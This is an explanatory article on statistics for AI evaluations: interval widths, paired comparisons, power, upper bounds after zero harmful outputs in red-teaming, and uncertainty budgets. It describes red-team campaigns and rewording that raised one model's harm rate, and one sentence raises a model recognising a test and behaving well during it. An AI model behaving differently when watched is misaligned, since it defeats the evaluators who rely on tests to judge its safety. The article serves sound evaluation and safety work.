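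Qiu also measured how clustering affects real scores by repeatedly drawing 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the target only 51% of the time. A ten-point lead between two models on such a test could be noise. Qiu calculates that going from five to ten variants per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%, so adding more variants would hardly help.

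Miller's correction needs a fair number of clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it failed on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave the right coverage. Qiu tried the bootstrap equivalent, which resamples whole templates or projects. Its 95% intervals contained the target 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one project, because a single project gives no information about how much projects differ.

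Qiu proposes taking ρ from earlier results or a pilot test and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%, but it worked less well for pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The shop would need to take ρ from elsewhere because 520 identical results contain no variation from which to estimate it. That value will be rough, since ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark, so a careful report would show the interval for more than one value of ρ.

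### Repeated runs

Evaluators often run every question several times, partly to make the score more precise. This reduces the variance within questions but not between them.

Zhou and colleagues ran each programming problem five times under each of two prompts. For the median model, differences between problems accounted for about 74% of the variance in single results. If the shop's questions behaved in the same way, its 83% would have these margins:

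| Target quantity | One run per question | Five runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 100 questions | ± 3.7 points | ± 1.7 points |
| Accuracy on all similar questions | ± 7.4 points | ± 6.6 points |

Pooling the 500 answers and treating them as 500 independent questions gives a margin of 3.3 points, which is wrong for both targets. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in their data, where the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

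Repeated runs narrow the interval more when a model's results on the same question vary more between runs. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two runs per question then reduce the variance by a third, four runs by half, and no number of runs by more than two thirds. Zhou and colleagues found a smaller benefit in practice. On about 80% of problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five. Even unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. They tested a single benchmark at a fairly low temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is), and repeated runs would probably help more at a higher temperature.

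They still recommend two or three runs, because an evaluator with only one run can't separate the two variances and so can't calculate the interval for benchmark accuracy. After that, money is usually better spent on new questions. By their figures, another run is the better choice only when a new question costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a model's attempt at one.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steady results with less computation. Suppose a model's chance of being right is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for a single run was already 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, so it doesn't change,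 and further runs can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. When a model answers a multiple-choice question without writing out its reasoning, Miller prefers to score it by the probability it assigns to the right option, which removes the variance within questions without changing the model.

### Mixed models

Evaluators can also estimate an AI model's ability and the difficulty of the questions together, using a generalized linear mixed model. In this statistical model, the chance of a right answer depends on both the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. It treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution, whose spread it estimates from the data.

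Keller and colleagues compared this approach with simpler ones on simulated data and on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's summary shows the comparison for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. All the methods gave similar accuracies, but the widths of the intervals differed:

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
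|---|---|---|
| Simple average, with the spread of results divided by √*n* | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Average over several runs per question, with a formula for each target | Valid and narrower | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not shown | The narrowest |

The mixed model gives a narrower confidence interval because it makes additional assumptions about the data. If those assumptions are wrong, the interval is wrong too, though the model provides some ways to check them.

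It also separates inconsistent answers from differences in difficulty between questions. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, a model tended to get the same question right or wrong every time, and some questions were much harder than others. On the argument task, the questions differed less in difficulty, and models were less consistent on each one. With several runs per question, the same analysis would show which pattern explains the shop's 83%.

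Mixed models are most useful when data are scarce and arranged in several layers. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a software framework from the UK AI Security Institute, fits Bayesian versions to tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. A low score on one reasoning test slightly lowers the estimate for another, which makes estimates based on only a few tasks more stable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies a mixed model to 29,923 results from 54 models, nine benchmarks and 13 scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent). It separates lasting differences between models from cases where a model happens to suit a particular benchmark or scaffold. Such a match can change a ranking even if average performance stays the same. The shop has one assistant and one test, so it doesn't need a mixed model, and Wilson's interval is enough for its quality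 score.

### Comparing two systems

Two scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so a manager who calls every overlap a tie, as many probably will, is using the wrong rule. Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 questions, and get 830 and 870 right. Their Wilson intervals overlap, running from 80.5% to 85.2% and from 84.8% to 88.9%. The difference is still statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 5% of the time if the assistants were equally accurate.

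The interval for the difference itself shows why. The standard errors of the two scores are 1.19 and 1.06 points. If the scores are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.19² + 1.06²) = 1.59 points. The 95% interval for the 4-point difference runs from 0.9 to 7.1 points, which excludes zero.

The two intervals overlap unless the gap exceeds the sum of their margins, about 2.3 + 2.1 = 4.4 points. But it is unlikely that one assistant was very unlucky and the other very lucky, so a gap of 3.1 points is already significant. A reader who only checks for overlap would therefore mistake a gap between 3.1 and 4.4 points for a tie. But if the intervals of two independent scores don't overlap, the scores do differ significantly.

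Even specialists commonly compare systems by checking whether their intervals overlap, although Arawjo writes that reading overlapping error bars by eye "does not answer the question". In a table of their method's advantages, Luettgau and colleagues infer a difference from intervals that don't overlap, which is safe but too strict, and equivalence from intervals that overlap fully, which is riskier. Two small tests will often produce wide, fully overlapping intervals even when the systems are far apart. To claim that two systems are equally good, an evaluator needs an interval for the difference that is both narrow and close to zero.

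If both assistants answered the *same* 1,000 questions, evaluators can do better still by comparing them question by question. Questions that both got right or both got wrong don't help to show which is better. Only the disagreements do, and McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses nothing else. If *d* is the share of questions on which the assistants disagree and *D* is the difference between their scores, then:

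standard error of the paired difference = √((*d* − *D*²) ÷ *n*)

If the assistants disagree on 100 of the 1,000 questions, with the better one right on 70 and the other on 30, pairing lowers the standard error from 1.59 to 0.99 points. The second row below shows a smaller gap, where pairing changes the conclusion.

| Correct answers out of 1,000 | Disagreements | Difference, unpaired | Difference, paired |
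|---|---|---|---|
| 830 and 870 | 100 (70 to 30) | 0.9 to 7.1 points | 2.1 to 5.9 points |
| 830 and 850 | 80 (50 to 30) | −1.2 to 5.2 points | 0.3 to 3.7 points |

Pairing makes a comparison more precise when both systems tend to do worse on the same questions, as they usually do. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on individual questions in popular benchmarks. Pairing requires no extra data collection, but it does require the result for each question, so a reader who has only two published totals can't use it.

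Simulation studies have reached different conclusions about the best formula for small paired tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the correlation between the two systems. Arawjo later compared it with a simpler adjustment by the statisticians Bonett and Price. He found that the simpler method had better coverage in the worst cases and ran much faster, while the Bayesian method deteriorated above about 125 items. Bonett and Price's method therefore seems the better default.

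Miller's example combines clustering and pairing. A fictional model called Galleon beats another called Dreadnought by 2.5 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH, but loses by 3.1 points on the coding benchmark HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM. The paired intervals for Galleon's lead are 1.2 to 3.8 points on MATH, −7.2 to 1.0 on HumanEval and −6.1 to 0.7 on MGSM. Only the MATH difference is significant, because the other two intervals include zero. MGSM's 2,500 questions are the same 250 questions in ten languages, and Dreadnought's lead there would also appear significant if an analyst treated them as unrelated.

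Miller says that a careful analyst would tend to reach the opposite of the first impression, but that conclusion is too strong. The intervals for HumanEval and MGSM lie mostly on Dreadnought's side of zero. They don't establish which model is better on these evaluations, but they don't show that the models are equal either.

### How many questions are enough?

Evaluators can use power analysis before a test to work out how large a difference it is likely to detect. Power is the probability that a test will give a significant result if a difference of a given size exists, and the usual target is 80%. For a paired comparison at the 5% level, the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately 2.8 × √(*d* ÷ *n*). If the shop compared two assistants on its 100 questions and they disagreed on ten (*d* = 0.1), that difference would be about nine points.

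Miller calculates that a test needs 969 independent questions to detect a difference of three points, and suggests at least 1,000 for new benchmarks. This calculation leaves out variation in scores from run to run. With the variation that Miller assumes elsewhere in the guide, and one run per question, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

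Many published rankings don't have this much power. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 322 test items, includes the calculation for its own leaderboard, at a stricter significance level of 1%. The smallest difference it can reliably detect among its top five systems is 3.6 points, but the largest gap between any of them is 2.8. Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking of 16 models, even with paired comparisons. Studies can still detect smaller differences, but less often. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, the smallest detectable difference is the size at which a study succeeds 80% of the time.

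When evaluators make many comparisons, some differences will probably look significant by chance. Arawjo describes a developer with eight models and five prompts, which makes 40 combinations and 780 possible pairs. If all 40 combinations were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about 39 significant differences on average. Evaluators therefore have to widen the intervals according to the number of comparisons, and a reader who sees only the winning combination needs to know how many others the evaluators tried.

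## What does a result of zero harmful outputs show?

The shop's evaluators sent 520 adversarial prompts and got no harmful replies. On those data alone, the best single guess at the harm rate is zero. But an assistant that averaged one harmful reply per 1,000 attempts would also have given none in this test more often than not. The evaluators can calculate how high the true rate would have to be before a result of zero became implausible.

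Call the harm rate *p*. One reply is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent replies are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful reply, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one harmful reply.

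Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand recommended this shortcut, the "rule of three", to doctors in 1983. For the shop it gives 3/520, or 0.58%. It is still close with only 20 trials, where it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995) argued in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that surgeons needed reminding of this. They calculated the bound for published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) expressed the same rule by saying that after no events in *n* patients, it would be quite possible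 to see three in another *n*. The shop could likewise get three harmful replies to its next 520 prompts even if the assistant hadn't changed.

The 0.57% is a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of error on the high side. The usual two-sided interval allows 2.5% on each side and would reach 0.71%. Either is acceptable if the report states which it uses.

### A million uses

Multiplying a harm rate by the number of uses gives the expected number of harms. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the observed failure rate for this calculation. The shop's observed rate is zero, so this method would predict no harm for any number of customers. Using the upper bound instead, a million uses could produce up to about 5,700 harmful replies.

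That number applies only if all million messages resemble the adversarial prompts, which is implausible for a shop. If one message in 1,000 is an attack of the kind the evaluators tried, a million messages contain 1,000 attacks, and the upper bound is about six harmful replies to them. The bound does not cover replies to the other 999,000 messages, because the 520 prompts included no ordinary ones.

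The number of failures also depends on how failure is defined. The stress-testing paper uses three definitions. The first counts only harmful replies, the second adds other replies that should have been refusals, and the third adds gibberish. One of its models, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish 6.1% of the time. Over a million uses, that is about 61,000 replies that count as failures only under the third definition.

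The figure of 5,700 is an upper bound, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) criticises the habit of treating such a bound as an estimate. Its example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a new dye for X-ray images. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new dye has one. The rule of three puts the new dye's risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's, though nothing suggests that the new dye is worse. Starting from a prior centred on the old dye's record, Winkler and colleagues get an expected risk of 0.022% and a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

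As they show themselves, their alternative depends heavily on the prior when the result is zero. Even priors that statisticians regard as neutral give different answers. If the shop's evaluators treat every harm rate as equally likely beforehand, they get an expected rate of 0.19% and an upper limit of 0.57%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives 0.10% and 0.37%. The plain bound is the better number to publish, since readers can check it without agreeing on a prior, but someone who has to decide about a launch needs more than the bound.

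### How far a clean result should shift a belief

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examines how much a result of zero harmful outputs should change beliefs about a model. Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. The method compares two hypotheses about the model's harm rate, a higher rate that would be a concern and a lower one that would be acceptable. In most of the paper's examples, the lower rate is half the higher one because a 50% reduction is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports.

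Take rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A model with the higher rate gets through 520 prompts without a harmful output 59% of the time, and a model with the lower rate 77% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − higher rate) ÷ (1 − lower rate))ⁿ = 0.77

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the updated odds. Someone who began at even odds, a 50% probability, ends at odds of 0.77 to 1, which lowers the probability only to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same 520 prompts give a ratio of 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to 7%. A clean result is therefore much stronger evidence against common harms than against rare ones.

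The formula can also be used to calculate how many prompts are needed for a chosen strength of evidence. Kaur does this for four harm rates and adds a second standard, false certification, which is the probability that a model with the stated harm rate still produces no harmful outputs in the test.

| What a clean result would establish | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
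| An upper bound on the harm rate | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| Odds of the higher rate halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds cut tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds cut a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The false-certification row comes from the same equation as the upper bound, solved for *n* instead of *p*. A run of 299 prompts with no harmful outputs has an upper bound of 1%, so it rules out a 1% harm rate at the usual confidence. With the shop's 520 prompts, an assistant with a 1% harm rate would have passed only 0.5% of the time, compared with 59% for a harm rate of 0.1% and 95% for a rate of 0.01%. These are probabilities of passing at a given harm rate. The share of passing models that are unsafe also depends on how many of the models tested are unsafe.

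At low enough rates, a test would need more prompts than an evaluator could realistically run. Kaur puts the maximum at 100,000 independent prompts. At that size, a clean result can't even halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. That rate would be acceptable for rude replies but not for help with a biological weapon. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular category of harm falls below this limit, because nobody has good measurements of the true rates. If one does, building larger benchmarks for it is a waste of effort, and the case for safety has to rest on other evidence.

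Kaur also argues that a result of zero harmful outputs can outweigh a single failure. This argument needs more careful treatment than it gets in the paper's introduction.

When comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful output. But both results favour the lower rate, because even one harmful output is fewer than the five or so expected at 1%. If the lower rate is half the higher, the paper's formulas show that a clean run outweighs a failure that points towards the higher rate only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Below that range, the failure is the stronger evidence. A reproducible failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, a possibility that no number of clean runs can rule out.

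### What the two errors cost

How small the likelihood ratio has to be depends on what is at stake. The shop's manager can make two mistakes: launching an assistant that is unsafe, or holding back one that is acceptable. Suppose the first costs *L* times as much as the second. Launching then has the lower expected cost only if the odds that the assistant is unsafe are no more than 1 to *L*. Those odds are the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the test has to achieve:

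likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ (*L* × odds before the test)

If an unsafe launch would be 100 times as bad as a delay and the manager starts from even odds, the ratio must be 0.01 or less. The last row of the table shows that this takes 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1% and 9,204 for 0.1%, and the shop has too few for either. If an unsafe launch were only ten times as bad, a ratio of 0.1 would be low enough, which takes 458 prompts at the 1% rate. Those 458 prompts would also be enough if an unsafe launch were 100 times as bad but the manager had good reason to put the odds at 1 to 10 before the test, perhaps because an earlier version had run for a year without trouble.

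Someone still has to pick the two numbers that go into the formula, even though Kaur presents the threshold as one that nobody has to pick by hand. A manager who wants to launch can get the answer they want by adjusting either number. But colleagues can see the numbers and argue with them, which is harder when the report gives only "0 harmful replies".

### Prompts, responses and campaigns

All these calculations need a count of independent trials, and it is easy to count the wrong thing. According to Kaur's account of the July 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts and found four on which it gave a response worse than a standard refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses.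 If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, that number could be anything from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses. The rate per response is the relevant one for a launch because users receive responses.

Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported the 328 prompts and the four failures but did not mention the repeated sampling. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), gave no counts, only the claim that the model was twice as good as its predecessor at giving harmless responses.

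A model that rarely gives a harmful answer when asked once can still give at least one to most questions when asked many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak. With one answer per question, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers per question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, a difference between the two models that didn't show up with one answer per question. The temperature setting also affects the result. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) sampled answers to one fixed prompt and found no harmful ones at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

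The shop's evaluators took one reply per prompt, so their 0.57% is an upper bound on the average harm rate over prompts of that kind. A few prompts could have a much higher rate, and a determined customer can send one of those repeatedly.

Expert testers cause a different counting problem because they study each reply and adapt the next attempt, rather than working through a fixed list. Kaur counts a hundred such attempts as one trial, since each depends on the one before, and a tester who starts from a bad idea may spend all hundred on it. For a second trial, another tester who has seen nothing of the first must start again. Counting each attempt as a trial would inflate the evidence a hundredfold.

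One trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, so a single failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same for a harm rate of 0.1%. Now suppose the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones. Five failures would cut the odds by a factor of only 7.6, because an attack that succeeds against most models of both kinds reveals little when it fails. The attack success rate, which is the usual headline figure, would be 90% for both campaigns if testers measured it on unsafe models.

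Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate the point, and real ones are hard to get. To measure the first, testers need a positive control, a model they know is unsafe in the relevant way. To measure the second, they need models they already know are acceptable, but the test was meant to find out whether a model is acceptable. A campaign would also be less informative than the control suggests if the model recognised the test and behaved well during it.

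### Where the calculation can go wrong

The 520 prompts may not be independent. If they consist of 52 tricks, each worded ten ways, with the modest correlation of 0.1 used earlier, the design effect reduces the effective sample size to about 274. Putting 274 into the formula raises the upper bound from 0.57% to 1.1%. Kaur warns against this shortcut and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between tricks. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 0.8%, so the shortcut overstates the increase.

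Splitting the prompts among several kinds of harm weakens the result further. If the 520 prompts cover ten categories equally, each category has 52 prompts and an upper bound of 5.6%. A simple correction that makes all ten bounds hold together with 95% confidence raises each to 9.7%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) discusses this problem for safety certification, where engineers monitor many possible failures and have seen none of them. Adding up the separate bounds, however, gives a total that is more pessimistic than the stated 5% level, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, because it assumes the worst for every category at once.

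The harm rates at the top of the claims table are assumptions, and each column is better read as the rate that the evaluator wants to rule out. Kaur writes of running a benchmark "on a category with a one percent base rate", but an evaluator who knew the rate would not need the test. The numbers also depend on setting the acceptable rate at half the rate to be ruled out. If it were set at a tenth, the claims in the rows on odds would need only a little over half as many prompts.

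The limit of 1 in 72,000 applies to tests that sample answers from the unaltered model. Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal activity to create a less safe copy, then sample answers from the copy. They weight each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the copy. An answer that the copy gives one time in ten and the original gives one time in 10,000 therefore counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, where plain sampling would find nothing 95% of the time. Kaur identifies faster methods of this sort as what could change the limit. So far they have changed it only in part, because this method requires access to the model's weights, measures the risk only for prompts that somebody has already thought of, and has been checked against plain samples of 10,000,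 which are too few to confirm much lower rates.

Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers to a given prompt and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. Any answers they missed could only add to the total, so the sum is a proven minimum for the harm rate on that prompt, provided that the classifier labels the answers correctly. This method can show that a harm rate is above zero even when thousands of ordinary samples contain no harmful answers, but it can't show that the rate is low.

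None of this helps if the test prompts differ from those the system will receive in use. In principle, finding no harmful outputs on one kind of prompt sets no limit on harm from another kind. Even small differences in wording can matter. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times, without trying to make it more effective at eliciting harm, and in one case the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real questions to chatbots and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This comparison covers only ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts that would settle this.

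Kaur acknowledges most of these limits and adds that the mathematics is elementary and dates back to 1983. Kaur also admits that it is a weakness to compare eight test suites on one scale when one measures over-refusal and another is a multiple-choice quiz. The conclusion that such suites are large enough to test for harm rates of 1% but far too small for 0.01% does not depend on that comparison, but it does require the prompts to be close to independent.

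### What to report with a zero

Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields, to be completed for each category of harm. Condensed and filled in for the shop, it looks like this:

| What to report | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Category of harm, and who might cause it | Not stated |
| Method and unit of counting | Fixed list; one prompt with one reply |
| Trials and harmful outputs | 520 and 0 |
| Correlation among related prompts | Unknown; 0.1 assumed |
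| Upper bound, without and with that correlation | 0.57% and about 0.8% |
| Smallest difference the test could detect, and its power | Not set in advance |
| Required likelihood ratio, with the costs and prior odds behind it | Not set in advance |
| Success rate of the attacks on models known to be unsafe, and on acceptable ones | Not measured |
| Strongest claim supported, if the prompts are independent | Odds cut tenfold for a 1% harm rate; only an upper bound for 0.1% |
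| Similarity to real use, and results with reworded prompts and new attacks | Not measured |
| Whether the true rate may be too low for any feasible test | Depends on the category |

Most of the entries require no extra work, because the evaluators already have the information or could have written it down before the test. The correlation is harder to obtain, and none of the nine developer documents that Kaur reviewed included it. For a category that may fall below the feasible limit, Kaur asks developers to state that clean results cannot certify it and to name the other evidence they rely on.

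## Which errors does a confidence interval leave out?

The shop's 95% interval of 74% to 89% comes from only two numbers, 83 correct answers and 100 questions, so it would be the same if the grader had been too lenient or if the model had seen the questions during training. It covers only sampling error, the variation in the result from using other questions or other runs.

Systematic errors push the score in one direction, and adding questions doesn't reduce them. Suppose the grader accepts some wrong answers, so that an assistant with a true accuracy of 80% tends to score 83%. With 100 questions, the simple interval around 83% is 75.6% to 90.4%, which still contains 80%. With 10,000 questions and the same grader, the interval would shrink to 82.3% to 83.7% and miss the true value.

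### The vocabulary of measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard documents on this problem. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), whose members include the International Bureau of Weights and Measures and the standards body ISO, maintains a guide to uncertainty and a vocabulary. The guide, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), originated with a survey of national laboratories in the late 1970s. Almost all of the 21 that replied wanted a common way to express uncertainty, but they disagreed on the method.

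In the vocabulary, JCGM (2012) calls the quantity someone intends to measure the *measurand*. For an evaluation, this is the target quantity. A more exact result needs a more detailed definition of the measurand. In the guide's example, a laboratory measuring a steel bar about a metre long must specify the temperature and air pressure if it wants the length to the nearest micrometre, but not if it wants the nearest millimetre. Any vagueness left in the definition sets a minimum uncertainty for the measurement, which JCGM calls definitional uncertainty. "The assistant's accuracy" is vague until the evaluators specify the instructions, filters and model version.

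JCGM also separates precision from trueness. Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree with one another, and it is what an ordinary confidence interval describes. Trueness is how close the average of infinitely many measurements would be to a reference value. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is precise but not true, and weighing yourself fifty times won't remove the error.

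Uncertainty usually has several components, and JCGM classifies them by how people estimate them. A Type A evaluation uses the statistics of repeated observations, as the shop's standard error does. A Type B evaluation uses other information, such as a calibration certificate, published data or experience. Both produce a standard uncertainty, an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation, so they can go into the same sum. An uncertainty budget is a statement of all the components and how the evaluators calculated and combined them.

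### A budget for the shop's quality score

Suppose three components of uncertainty matter for the shop's 83%. The standard uncertainty from sampling is the 3.8 points already calculated. To measure the effect of prompt wording, the evaluators rewrite the questions in several styles, from curt to chatty. After allowing for ordinary variation between runs, they find that the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across styles.

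Their only estimate of the grading error is the judgement of a colleague who has read some of the grader's decisions. The colleague thinks grading errors could shift the score by up to 2.6 points in either direction, and has no reason to favour any value in that range. The standard deviation of a flat distribution is half its width divided by √3, so the standard uncertainty is 2.6 ÷ √3 = 1.5 points.

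| Component | Type of evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A | 3.8 points | 70% |
| Prompt wording | A | 2.0 points | 19% |
| Grading | B | 1.5 points | 11% |
| Combined | | 4.5 points | 100% |

If the three errors are independent, their variances add, and the combined standard uncertainty is √(3.8² + 2² + 1.5²), or about 4.5 points. Adding the components directly would give 7.3 points, which would be right only if the errors were perfectly correlated.

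The evaluators multiply the 4.5 points by a coverage factor, usually 2 or 3, to get a range that probably contains the true value. A factor of 2 gives about 95% coverage when the errors are close to normally distributed. With that factor, the result is 83% ± 9 points, or 74% to 92%, compared with ± 7.4 points for sampling alone. JCGM avoids the term "confidence interval" for such a range unless every component comes from a Type A evaluation.

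The evaluators can use the error budget to decide what to improve. A perfect grader would reduce the margin only from 9.1 to 8.6 points, while four times as many questions would reduce it to 6.3. Even with unlimited questions, the margin would still be 5 points, because the errors from wording and grading would remain.

This budget assumes that its components don't overlap and that errors are independent, and both assumptions need checking. If the original 100 questions already varied in style as much as customers' questions do, the sampling component includes some of the effect of wording, and the budget counts that part twice. Errors may also be correlated. In an example from JCGM, a laboratory calibrates ten resistors against one standard resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. Connected in series, the ten have a combined uncertainty of 1 ohm, because any error in the standard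 affects all of them equally. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.32 ohms. Similarly, if one grader marks all 100 answers, its error doesn't average out over the questions.

### Correcting a known error

When evaluators know the size and direction of an error, they should correct the score. Suppose they compare the grader with human markers and find that it adds 3 points. Their best estimate falls from 83% to 80%. If the correction is uncertain by about 1.5 points, the result is 80% ± 9 points, or 71% to 89%. They could instead keep the 83% and widen the margin by 3 points, but the resulting range of 71% to 95% has the same lower end and includes six points at the upper end for which they have no evidence. JCGM accepts the wider margin only in very special circumstances, such as when applying a separate correction to every reading would cost too much.

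Graders need this attention because a language model often does the scoring in automated evaluations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) notes in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*. For rare harms, the correction can be larger than the corrected figure itself. Suppose that in a later and larger test, the grader flags 3% of 10,000 replies as harmful. Human checks show that it catches 90% of harmful replies (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 98% of harmless ones (its specificity). The flagged share is made up of harmful replies that the grader catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

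flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.011

The true rate is therefore about 1.1%, not 3%. Of the 300 flagged replies, about 102 are harmful and 198 are false alarms. Even a specificity of 98% produces many false alarms when nearly all the replies are harmless.

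This estimate depends heavily on the specificity. At a specificity of 98.5%, the estimated true rate would be 1.7%, and at 97.5% it would be 0.6%. At 97%, false alarms would account for every flag, and the estimate would be zero. To estimate the specificity with a standard error of half a point, the evaluators would need human labels for almost 800 harmless replies. Even then, the remaining uncertainty in the specificity would contribute about 0.56 points of uncertainty to the estimated true rate, three times as much as sampling does.

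The error in the specificity starts as a random error, because another 800 replies would have given a slightly different figure. It becomes systematic once the evaluators use that figure to correct every later score, because it then shifts all of those scores in the same direction. JCGM gives this kind of change as a reason for classifying components of uncertainty by how people evaluate them, rather than as "random" or "systematic".

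The shop's original result of zero harmful replies could hide a different error, because the grader may have missed some harmful replies. A grader with 98% specificity would wrongly flag about ten of 520 harmless replies, so it would almost never return a zero. The shop's grader must therefore flag very little. If it never raises a false alarm and catches 90% of harmful replies, the upper bound on the harm rate rises only from 0.57% to 0.64%. The bound is 1.1% if it catches half of them and 5.7% if it catches a tenth. The evaluators can measure the share it catches by giving it replies that people have already judged harmful.

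### Errors of unknown size

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or close copies of them. It usually raises the score, because the model can recall answers it could not have worked out. If 20 of the shop's 100 questions were contaminated and the assistant got all 20 right, it answered 63 of the other 80 correctly, or 79%, compared with 83% on the full test. The evaluators can do this calculation only if they know which questions to remove, and a company that buys its model from somebody else rarely knows what was in the training data.

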